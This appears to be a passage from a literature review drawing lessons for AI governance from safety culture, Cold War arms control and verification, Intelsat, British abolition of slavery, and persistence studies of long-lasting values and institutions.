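These studies also mostly count falls, cuts and other common injuries, which may reveal little about disasters. In 2010, executives visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig to mark seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day of work. The rig exploded that same day, killing 11 people. The surveys support the claim that safety culture matters, but they can't be used to estimate how much it would reduce the risk from a frontier AI project.

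### What managers and regulators could change

The Thiokol engineers spoke up before the Challenger launch, which suggests that protecting dissent isn't enough on its own. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which people assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect when others could tell the disagreement wasn't genuine. They think critics need independence, access to information and real influence, and that managers should agree in advance which concerns will stop the work.

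Large internet companies already do something like this to keep their services running. Managers set a limit on how much disruption they will tolerate, and the company delays new launches once a service exceeds it. Executives can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and triggers a formal review. This works partly because outages cost the company money. Kroll and colleagues expect that where safety goes against a company's interests, outside pressure, for instance from regulators, will be needed.

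OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for its most severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what happened at NASA. It is a sensible response to the decision of 27 June, but it is too new to have a record. It also depends on people not dismissing alerts too readily, which some of Anthropic's reviewers did.

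Since 1976, American pilots who report their mistakes to a scheme run by NASA have received some protection from penalties. Kroll and colleagues see such schemes in aviation and medicine as models for AI. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but engines, navigation and training have also improved, so it is hard to tell how much the NASA scheme contributed.

The evidence is better for some smaller changes. Kroll and colleagues report that team training can substantially improve safety when it helps junior staff to overcome hierarchy. In an experiment published in 2002, the psychologist Dov Zohar gave supervisors at a maintenance centre weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers, and minor injuries fell. When eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical checklist, the death rate after operations fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. But when 101 hospitals in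 Ontario adopted surgical checklists, the rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and they were required to use the checklist, so some staff may have filled it in without doing the checks.

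## Past diplomacy over dangerous technologies

Rival states can limit a dangerous technology only by agreement, and they have seldom reached one. The table compares some of the best-known attempts to do so with Intelsat, an organisation through which the United States shared a new technology, mostly with its allies.

| Case | Relations between the parties | Shared sense of danger | Verification | Scientists outside government | Result |
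|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Wartime allies turning into enemies | Strong among American scientists and voters, weak in Stalin | International ownership and inspection inside every country | Drafted the original scheme, then lost control of it | No agreement; Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Hostile, with more contact after the Cuban missile crisis | Strong, because of fallout and fear of war | From a distance | Warned of fallout and proposed ways to monitor tests | Tests moved underground |
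| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Rivals in a period of détente | Moderate | Satellites | Argued against missile defence for years beforehand | Lasted until the US withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The same | Weak | None | Helped persuade the US to give up its weapons | Still in force; the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Mixed, but with little rivalry over the issue | Strong and growing | National reports, which scientists can check by sampling the air | Discovered the problem | Almost complete phase-out |
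| Intelsat, 1964–73 | Mostly friendly | None; the attraction was a shared benefit | Little needed | Minor | Global satellite network by 1969 |

### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan was the American proposal of June 1946 to put nuclear energy under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how scientists prepared the way for it. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and start negotiating. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but their meeting mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. After Hiroshima, scientists had much more influence. Early in 1946 the State Department asked a group of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to design a system of control.

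The consultants assumed that inspections alone wouldn't be enough. They proposed that a United Nations authority own the raw materials for bombs and run every plant with a military use. It would spread these plants across several countries, so that no country would be far behind if the system collapsed. They also hoped to treat reactor fuel so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it, but other scientists soon criticised this idea, and it never worked.

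Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. He proposed abolishing the Security Council veto in atomic matters and wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining leverage was American ignorance of its uranium and its research, and that under the plan it would have to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. The Soviet counter-proposal was just as one-sided. It would have required the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months of taking effect, when only the United States had any, and left each country to punish its own violators. In December the American plan got ten votes and two abstentions, one of them from the Soviet Union, which amounted to a veto.

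American policy was muddled. In January 1946 military planners assumed they had 196 bombs when the country had about seven. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer thinking would have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors, and many American officials wanted to keep a monopoly they expected to last for years. The two countries were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran.

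Zaidi and Dafoe list some changes that might have been enough to bring nuclear weapons under international control, including Stalin's death in 1945, fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia, equal military strength, and leaders who cared far more about the long run. Most of these are changes in context, so the case supports the view that context matters. It gives much less reason to think that deliberate efforts could have changed the outcome, since no scientist or diplomat in 1946 could have brought about any of these changes. The combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

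### Why arms control is rare

Military spending came to about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2 percent of world output. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think one reason is that a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting its rival look, but the rival will also see things the state wants to hide. They therefore think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete.

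Their model has one state that promises not to arm and another that watches it. In each period, a secret effort to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. G is how much better off the cheat is with the new weapon than after getting caught. S is what the two states save between them by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. If we ignore a small discount for the future, the promise is believable when

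[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the weapon appears or because monitors find the work in progress. The right side is the expected gain from trying to build the weapon.

If S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and λ is 10 percent, the other state expects to gain 3 by cheating, so the watching state must catch at least 22 percent of secret efforts in each period. If the other state could arm twice as fast, with λ at 20 percent, it would expect to gain 7, and the watching state would have to catch at least 62.5 percent.

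Spies and satellites are sometimes good enough for this, and the states can then make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise they need an open deal, with inspectors. Suppose that inspections that could catch more than half of all secret efforts would also reveal so many targets and weaknesses that the watching state would rather attack than keep the agreement. The slower state could safely accept inspections that catch between 22 and 50 percent. For the faster one, no level of inspection would be both convincing and safe, so this trade-off between transparency and security would prevent a deal however much both governments wanted one. The model implies that if inspections could reveal only compliance, a deal would always be possible, even between enemies strongly tempted to cheat.

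Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the most vivid of their cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which senior American officials took as a sign of guilt. Yet inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States could also have helped someone kill Saddam Hussein. The office that hid the programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving inspectors what they wanted would endanger the regime.

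Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq War would not have happened without the trade-off. That seems too confident, because some American officials wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. Their evidence on the Cold War also comes much more from American files than Soviet ones. The arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries, which makes the trade-off important but doesn't show how often it was decisive.

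### Treaties that needed no inspectors

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so it was hard to hide from spies. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, whom Britain refused to admit.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided inspections in a similar way. American negotiators wanted at least seven a year to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. The Soviet Union, which suspected espionage, offered no more than three. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect without inspections, but still allowed tests underground. Fallout decreased, but the United States carried out more tests after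 the treaty than before it.

By 1972 satellites had made more ambitious limits possible. A proposed freeze on missile numbers had failed in 1964 partly because it required inspectors. Later agreements limited launchers, which satellites could count, instead of the missiles inside them. The ABM Treaty, signed in 1972, restricted each superpower to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar in a place the treaty didn't allow, and six years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation.

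The Biological Weapons Convention had no monitoring. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, and many officials thought such weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

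Inspections for biological weapons would have been difficult, since a small laboratory can make either vaccines or weapons and be cleaned in days. Leitenberg and Zilinskas write in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that the United States turned down routine inspections even after it discovered the Soviet programme, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

The Montreal Protocol addressed a much easier problem. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. British researchers reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to halve CFC production, and they later agreed to end it. Governments report their own figures, but anyone can sample the air to check them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of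 one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China without learning anything about the country's armed forces. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the ABM Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that even tense rivals can cooperate once their leaders see that a danger is shared. The ABM Treaty is the better example. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's figures, cutting CFCs was worth far more to Americans than it cost even if no other country joined in, so the United States didn't need to trust other countries. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund set up in 1990 helped poorer members pay for the change.

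### How far scientists influenced governments

The Pugwash conferences, the standard example of Track 2 dialogue, have brought scientists from rival countries together to discuss nuclear weapons since 1957. Participants came as private individuals, but the Soviet ones needed official permission to travel, and many of the Americans advised their government. Supporters of Pugwash claim that Western scientists persuaded Soviet colleagues, some of whom held senior posts in weapons research, and that these colleagues then persuaded officials in Moscow, which led to changes in Soviet policy.

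Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives much of the credit for nuclear arms control to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared beliefs about how a problem works and what to do about it. Nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders' expectations of one came from these experts' abstract theories. The experts' ideas later spread to other countries.

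In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists who had changed their minds about arms policy helped to change their leaders' minds as well. His best evidence concerns missile defence. In 1964 American scientists told a Pugwash meeting in India that defences would only lead the other side to build more missiles. This was not the Soviet view, and the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same argument when American leaders put it to him in 1967. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. Outsiders could get a hearing more easily in Washington than in Moscow, but the few who reached the top of the Soviet system could change policy more easily because they had only a handful of people to convince.

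The rival explanation is that both governments were following their interests and found the scientists useful. An essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences argues that in the 1960s and 1970s American leaders used arms control as part of a broader strategy to manage the dispute over Germany and respond to the spread of power and nuclear technology to the decolonising world. Soviet leaders also had practical reasons to limit missile defences. Their system around Moscow worked poorly, and in 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved an American one. On this view, unofficial meetings gave governments some good publicity and a deniable way to try out ideas.

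If Soviet policy in 1964 favoured missile defence, Moscow can't have been using Pugwash as cover for a ban it had already decided on. But the timing doesn't show that the scientists caused the change in policy, because the American programme and the Soviet technical problems came in the same few years. Adler's point about theories suggests that both explanations could be partly right. Soviet leaders may have acted in their own interest, but they first had to accept a theory in which defences could make them less safe. In the Spanish version of their essay, *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa* (1992), Adler and Haas themselves accept that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support the practices that experts create.

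The talks on nuclear testing show that scientists' ideas could reach a national leader and still change little. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, Soviet and American scientists proposed sealed automatic instruments that would detect underground tests with fewer visits by foreigners. By December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered to accept three of them. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, so nobody needed the instruments. The informal contacts of that period also did some harm by giving Khrushchev the impression that the United States would settle for two or three inspections a year. He felt deceived when it asked for more.

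In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. American scientists were working there by July, though Soviet governments had resisted foreign monitors for decades. Letting them in was a real concession, but it also publicised a halt in Soviet testing that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the United States to copy, which it didn't.

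Good relations between scientists can also make them too trusting. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons. In the 1980s he found it plausible that contaminated meat had caused an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, as the Soviets claimed. He later led the team that disproved this.

There is fairly good evidence that unofficial talks gave governments ideas they used, but much weaker evidence that they led any government to sign a treaty it would otherwise have refused. Historians have also concentrated on the meetings that seemed to produce results, and many others presumably produced none.

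### Whether better relations come first

In Coe and Vaynman's model, states don't need to trust each other when monitoring is reliable and harmless. Better relations should help mainly when inspections would expose other secrets, because those secrets are less dangerous if the other side doesn't want to exploit them. Iraq, for example, could have shown inspectors its palaces at much lower risk if the United States hadn't been trying to overthrow its government.

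The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) is the best example of designing inspections to expose fewer secrets. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites alone couldn't verify compliance. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, which the Soviet Union refused and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept in their own country. Negotiators later settled for narrower inspections. The American proposal gave inspectors access to one production plant, where a sensor could tell whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing but not dangerous to reveal. Gorbachev's wish for better relations probably made that conclusion easier to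 reach, but the sensor and narrower access would have reduced the risk of exposing secrets anyway.

Better relations do less to make inspections acceptable if the information inspectors gather will still be useful after relations worsen. The position of a bunker, for example, may still be useful to an enemy ten years later. Better relations may not help at all if a country wants to keep the secret from its friends. In the 1930s British ministers opposed inspections partly because these would have shown France how little Britain could do to defend it.

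States have reached arms control agreements without first becoming friendly. The test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both leaders into closer contact. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty less than three weeks after Nixon announced the mining of North Vietnamese ports that Soviet ships were using. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, warns against treating negotiations as a sign that states are becoming more cooperative. He argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that the ABM Treaty's supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage. Warmer relations don't guarantee compliance either, since the Soviet biological weapons programme grew during détente.

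Friendlier relations can reduce the demand for treaties. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many former advocates of binding arms control decided in the 1990s that joint projects and voluntary openness would reduce nuclear dangers faster. Worse relations have damaged existing treaties. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three abandoned before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, including the INF Treaty. A year after the invasion, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons.

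The United States and the Soviet Union reached arms control agreements in 1972 despite deeply opposed aims. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia don't want the kind of stability the United States wants. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the more defensible point that clever verification is useless until both sides are at least willing to consider a deal. Relations may therefore have to improve first, but the improvement can be slight, and a frightening crisis can produce it. After that, better relations and agreements seem to encourage each other, so it is very hard to tell how much each contributed.

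### Intelsat and temporary agreements

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States was far ahead in the technology and wanted a system under Western leadership, but other countries wanted access without permanent American control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains how they compromised. Under interim agreements in 1964, the United States got 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed more than a simple majority. The United States promised to renegotiate the agreements in return for quick and favourable terms.

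Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing. The promised talks on permanent terms began that same year, and the new agreements, which capped any member's vote at 40 percent, took effect in 1973. Forethought believes that making the first deal temporary helped bring other countries in. American control of the technology must have helped too, since those countries had few alternatives.

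Forethought has used Intelsat as the main model for its proposed international AGI project, which avoids locking in major decisions where possible. Temporary terms are a sensible way to start when nobody knows what the permanent ones should be. But a promise to renegotiate is only reassuring if the leading country will still need its partners later. The United States needed other countries to connect international calls, whereas a country that had already built AGI might not need any partners. Intelsat also brought friendly countries together more than it reconciled enemies, and the Soviet bloc set up its own satellite organisation in 1971.

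### Applying these cases to AI

Six cases are too few to separate the possible causes of success or failure. The Montreal Protocol had convincing science, cheap monitoring, little military rivalry and producers who were developing substitutes, and any of these might explain its success. Zaidi and Dafoe describe their study as a single observation, whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They suggest learning from how people formed beliefs and made decisions in 1946 rather than from the Baruch Plan's failure.

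AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that mostly make agreement harder. Warheads are physical objects that need rare materials, whereas anyone who obtains a copy of an AI model can copy it again. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the chances of controlling a technology's military uses depend on how easily outsiders can tell them from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is widespread, close inspection exposes much that has nothing to do with the agreement. AI seems to have both problems. The chips and data centres that train frontier models are a partial exception because, like battleships, they are large, expensive and slow to build, and proposals for verifying AI agreements often focus on them.

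Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can be sure of retaliating, and that AI has no obvious point after which further advances are worth much less. Hiroshima also made the danger of nuclear weapons clear to everyone. The accident risks of AI are subtler and depend more on theory, so rival governments may find it harder to agree that they face the same threat.

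Another difference is that governments controlled nuclear technology in 1946, whereas private companies develop most frontier AI. Inspectors would see trade secrets as well as military ones, so a company might resist them even if its government had nothing to hide. The less famous precedents may be more useful here. Intelsat's definitive agreement let each country sign through a public or private telecommunications body, so companies could take part directly. The chemical company DuPont came to support international limits on CFCs in 1986, when it was already working on replacements it could sell. A limit on frontier AI, however, would not give its developers a similar replacement to sell.

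## Historical evidence on changing values and institutions

People who hope to change the values around AI often cite the abolition of slavery, because it followed a deliberate campaign and has lasted. Britain's Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833, even though slave owners, unlike the companies that gave up CFCs, could not expect to sell something else instead.

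MacAskill gives the campaign against slavery a large role in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He judges long-term effects by their significance (how good or bad a state of affairs is while it lasts), their persistence (how long it lasts) and their contingency (whether it would have come about anyway). Contingency is the hardest to establish. If slavery in the British Empire would have ended in 1883 without the campaign, the campaigners brought freedom 50 years sooner. That would still be an immense achievement, but it would be little evidence that anyone can shape the far future.

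### From private unease to a campaign

People objected to slavery on moral grounds long before anyone organised against it. Roman and medieval lawyers described slavery as contrary to nature but accepted that human law allowed it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown compares this attitude to the way people now eat meat while knowing the case against it. He thinks people seldom act on a moral belief when doing so is inconvenient, so the puzzle is why some Britons eventually acted against slavery.

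Quakers, a Protestant sect, supplied the first organisers. They had owned slaves since they settled in the Americas, but they had no fixed doctrine and tolerated dissent more than most churches did. One dissenter was Benjamin Lay, who had seen slavery in Barbados and staged dramatic protests to shame slave owners. American Quakers gradually came to treat giving up slaves as part of being a Quaker. Those in London agreed readily, since England had hardly any slaveholding, but they refused when the Americans asked them to lobby Parliament. Brown told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that taking the message outside the sect was a big jump. He gives much of the credit to Anthony Benezet, a Quaker who sent pamphlets all over the American colonies and England.

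The American colonies' quarrel with Britain gave Benezet his opportunity. Colonists who objected to taxes and laws made in London appealed to their natural rights, and Benezet asked about the natural rights of the people they had enslaved. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side was proposing to free anyone, but by blaming each other they both treated slavery as something people had chosen, and opposing it became a way to show virtue. Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) traces much of the British antislavery movement's power to a desire for moral worth after Britain lost the American war.

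In 1787 a small group in London founded a committee to abolish the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important figure in England, saw the campaign partly as a way to make his name. The campaigners circulated a diagram of a slave ship with 454 people packed into its hold, and the potter Josiah Wedgwood's firm designed a seal showing a kneeling man in chains. Local groups flooded Parliament with petitions, and many families stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. Within five years, in 1792, the House of Commons voted for gradual abolition, according to a chronology by the Sentience Institute, which studies past movements for lessons about ending animal farming. The House of Lords postponed the measure, and a conservative reaction to the French Revolution then stalled the campaign for years.

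Most abolitionists expected slavery to decline once the trade stopped in 1807, but it didn't. In 1823 they began asking for better treatment of enslaved people. Caribbean slaveholders wouldn't cooperate, so in 1830 abolitionists demanded full emancipation, which Parliament granted three years later.

### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

Brown argues that the movement against slavery was contingent. Natural rights had been a familiar idea for centuries without producing such a movement, so he doubts that the idea would eventually have done so by its own logic. The movement also arose when the slave trade was at its height. Brown argues that Britain's elite had kept quiet about slavery because everyone except the enslaved benefited from it, and that only the American Revolution gave part of that elite a reason to make it an issue. Without the revolution, slaveholders in North America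 and the Caribbean would probably have fought any interference from London.

He admits that nobody can prove this. He is also less consistent than readers of MacAskill might expect. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the 19th century were "very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that they weren't inevitable, and declines to call them unlikely or highly contingent. The weaker claim is easier to defend because abolition spread around the world in a single wave, so historians have no independent cases from which to estimate how often it would have happened.

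MacAskill concludes, more boldly, that the modern world could have had widespread legal slavery. He argues that freedom has not progressed steadily, pointing out that slavery in China grew and declined repeatedly over two thousand years and that Nazi Germany used about 11 million forced labourers. He also thinks people can live with moral inconsistency for a very long time. The historian David Eltis takes the more moderate view that the general spread of liberal ideas in north-western Europe made abolition very likely. If Eltis is right, some of the credit given to the committee of 1787 belongs to the many writers who spread those ideas.

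Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that Brown and MacAskill emphasise different kinds of contingency. Brown mostly means that the moment was unusual, while MacAskill means that activists could have chosen differently. The difference matters to anyone trying to bring about such change deliberately. A Quaker activist like Benezet could not have brought about the loss of the American colonies, but he could write pamphlets and have his arguments ready when the political quarrel made people willing to listen.

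Cargill and John (2021) are more optimistic about small groups in *The Long View*, a collection of essays for philanthropists. Cargill attributes a surprising amount of moral progress to a few pioneers. One was John Howard, an 18th-century sheriff who visited nearly every county jail in England and Wales, where jailers commonly held acquitted people until they paid fees. He took his evidence to the House of Commons, which passed two reform acts. Howard's case shows that one determined person can change an institution quickly, but Cargill picked him because he succeeded, so the case is little evidence of how often such efforts work.

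### Profits, votes and revolts

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were in decline and its new industries no longer needed them. In his view, the abolitionists' moral language hid economic motives. Seymour Drescher responded in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still thriving and that abolition did Britain real economic damage. MacAskill adds that the price of sugar in British shops rose by about half after emancipation.

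Accounts differ on whether most historians think Britain abolished the slave trade for economic reasons. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?*, James Walvin writes that a general consensus now favours economic reasons. MacAskill reports that several leading historians of abolition, including Drescher, broadly agreed with him that the economic explanation had failed. Nicholas Radburn, also writing in the History Today feature, describes the slave system of 1787 as thriving and profitable. Brown knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. This evidence seems to count against Williams's claim that the colonies were dying, but it doesn't show that money was unimportant.

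Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, tested whether industrialisation increased opposition to slavery, using about 12,000 anti-slavery petitions that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. They compared 9,134 parishes and estimated how fast each was industrialising from its coal deposits and whether it had a water mill in the 15th century. These features predate the campaign, so anti-slavery feeling can't have caused them. Parishes that industrialised more sent more petitions. On a surviving petition from Manchester in 1806, manufacturers were the largest group of signatories and tended to sign earlier than others.

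The manufacturers had little to lose, as only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to Caribbean plantations, compared with 30 percent of members with merchant interests, 15 percent of the gentry and 7 percent of the titled nobility. But the nobility were no friendlier to abolition than the merchants, so income from slavery alone doesn't explain the votes. Figueroa and Fouka also analysed parliamentary speeches and found that industrialists talked more about harm and fairness, even when the subject wasn't slavery. They conclude that values and interests both mattered. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, and word counts are a rough guide to what a politician sincerely believed. But their account fits the timing well, since industry gave money and influence to people who already disliked slavery and had little to lose by opposing it.

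Revolts by enslaved people also increased support for abolition. In *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, Leon-Ablan (2024) finds that members of Parliament for English and Welsh constituencies were more likely to support abolition if their residents owned slaves in colonies that had revolts. He estimates that revolts account for 37 to 43 votes. After a large revolt in Jamaica, exports fell, security cost more and the price of enslaved people dropped, which gave owners more reason to accept compensation. The study is an unfinished draft, so the figures could change, but the mechanism is plausible and most accounts of the campaign leave it out.

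Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, criticises MacAskill for a similar omission, saying that he credits abolition to moral change and neglects revolution, war and the buying-off of slave owners. MacAskill does say that a full account would cover resistance by enslaved people. He concentrates on the Quakers because resistance was common throughout history, whereas a successful campaign by people who benefited from slavery was new. That is a reasonable way to find out what was unusual about Britain, but a poor way to divide up the credit, because resistance may have been necessary for abolition even though it was common.

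To buy off the slave owners, Parliament paid them £20 million, about 5 percent of national output. It gave the people they had enslaved nothing and made most of them keep working for their former owners as "apprentices". The government's first plan would have made this last 12 years. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) defends the payment as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and the United States both ended it through war, which supports the point about peace. Dumas (2012) shows how slavery's defenders benefited from negotiating. They formed committees, published propaganda and worked with Parliament on plans that secured them several more years of plantation labour.

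### How far the change went, and why it lasted

Slavery is now illegal everywhere, though it continues in secret. Brown attributes this largely to British power. After 1815 Britain put diplomatic and military pressure on other countries to end their slave trades. MacAskill cites an estimate that this cost Britain almost 2 percent of its national income a year until 1867. Brown even says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Haiti is an obvious exception, since its people freed themselves before Britain banned even the slave trade.

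Abolition was easier to reverse where no strong state backed it. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it eight years later. So abolition lasted partly because British naval supremacy lasted, which gave other countries time to adopt laws and habits of their own. A new moral norm without a powerful sponsor might be much less likely to last.

The change in values was also narrower than the change in law. Brown says nearly everyone on the European side still believed in racial inferiority, and abolitionists rarely asked enslaved people what they wanted. But the campaign also had effects its founders hadn't planned. Campaigners for women's rights learned from it, and Brown thinks disgust at whipping on plantations helped turn people against flogging in the Royal Navy.

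### Measuring effects that last for centuries

Economists have tried to measure how long the past affects values. In persistence studies, they take a historical fact about many places or peoples, such as how many people slave traders took from each, and test whether it predicts attitudes or incomes today. They then try to rule out other explanations, for instance that poor soil caused both the history and the present outcome.

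Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon's *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011) combines shipping and ethnic records with a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people in 17 African countries, who rated their trust in others from 0 to 3. People from groups that had lost more members to the slave trade trusted less. The estimate implies that trust in neighbours is about 0.4 points lower in a group that lost ten people per square kilometre than in a group that lost nobody. The suggested reason is that raiders often relied on betrayal, so suspicion was sensible and parents passed it on.

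To check that the slave trade caused the mistrust, Nunn and Wantchekon used a group's historical distance from the coast, which affected how exposed it was to traders, and the result held up. They also compared the history of a person's ethnic group with the history of the place where they now lived. The group's history mattered about twice as much, which suggests that people carried mistrust with them and didn't just respond to bad local government.

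In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn studied how ancestral use of the plough relates to women's work today. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with looking after children, so it tended to make farming men's work. They used records of about 1,200 ethnic groups to estimate what share of each country's people had ancestors who used the plough. After allowing for other differences, women's participation in the workforce in 2000 was about 15 percentage points lower where all the ancestors had used it than where none had. As a check, they compared crops that suit the plough, such as wheat, with crops that don't, such as millet. They also found that among daughters of immigrants living in the same country, those with plough-using ancestors were less likely to work.

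Morgan Kelly objected in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. If a study covers 400 districts that come in clusters of ten near-copies, it has only about 40 independent observations, and its margin of error should be about three times as wide as the usual formula gives. A result that seemed overwhelming at four standard errors from zero would then be only about 1.3 away, which chance could easily produce.

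Kelly re-examined 27 studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable with computer-generated noise that varied smoothly across the map, as real geography does. In most of the studies, the noise often fitted the modern outcome better than the historical variable did.

Many researchers, including Nunn and Wantchekon, already correct for similarity between neighbours, but these corrections help little if the similarity extends further than they assume. A better reply to the criticism is that some of the evidence compares immigrants' children within one country. These children share the same laws, schools and employers, so smooth geographical noise is a less convincing explanation for differences between them, though their families may still differ in ways that have nothing to do with ploughs. On balance, it's reasonable to believe that values can last for centuries while distrusting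 the exact size of any one effect.

Even if every estimate were right, these studies would show only how long such effects last, not whether people can produce them deliberately. Slave traders weren't trying to make Africans suspicious of their neighbours, and farmers didn't adopt the plough to keep women at home. Accidental effects may also last longer than deliberate ones, if deliberate ones attract more opposition.

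### Whether institutions are a better target

In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue that the case for caring about the distant future is stronger for institutions than for individual acts. Their view, institutional longtermism, is that we should often give significant weight to institutions' expected long-term effects when judging them. Institutions have more power than individuals; the US federal government spent about $6 trillion in 2022. Good institutions help with almost any large problem, and institutions tend to last because people build later decisions on them. New technology could make them last even longer, up to the point of value lock-in.

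Their philosophical reasons are that common objections to longtermism apply less to governments than to individuals. One objection is that following it means gambling on tiny chances of success. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so maximizing expected value means choosing it over saving 100 people for certain, which many people find absurd. An individual's donation to a long-term cause may resemble this gamble, but a government usually has a much better chance of making a difference. Governments can also solve problems that need many people to act together. They have no families or private projects to sacrifice, and most people already expect legislators to be impartial in a way that parents needn't be.

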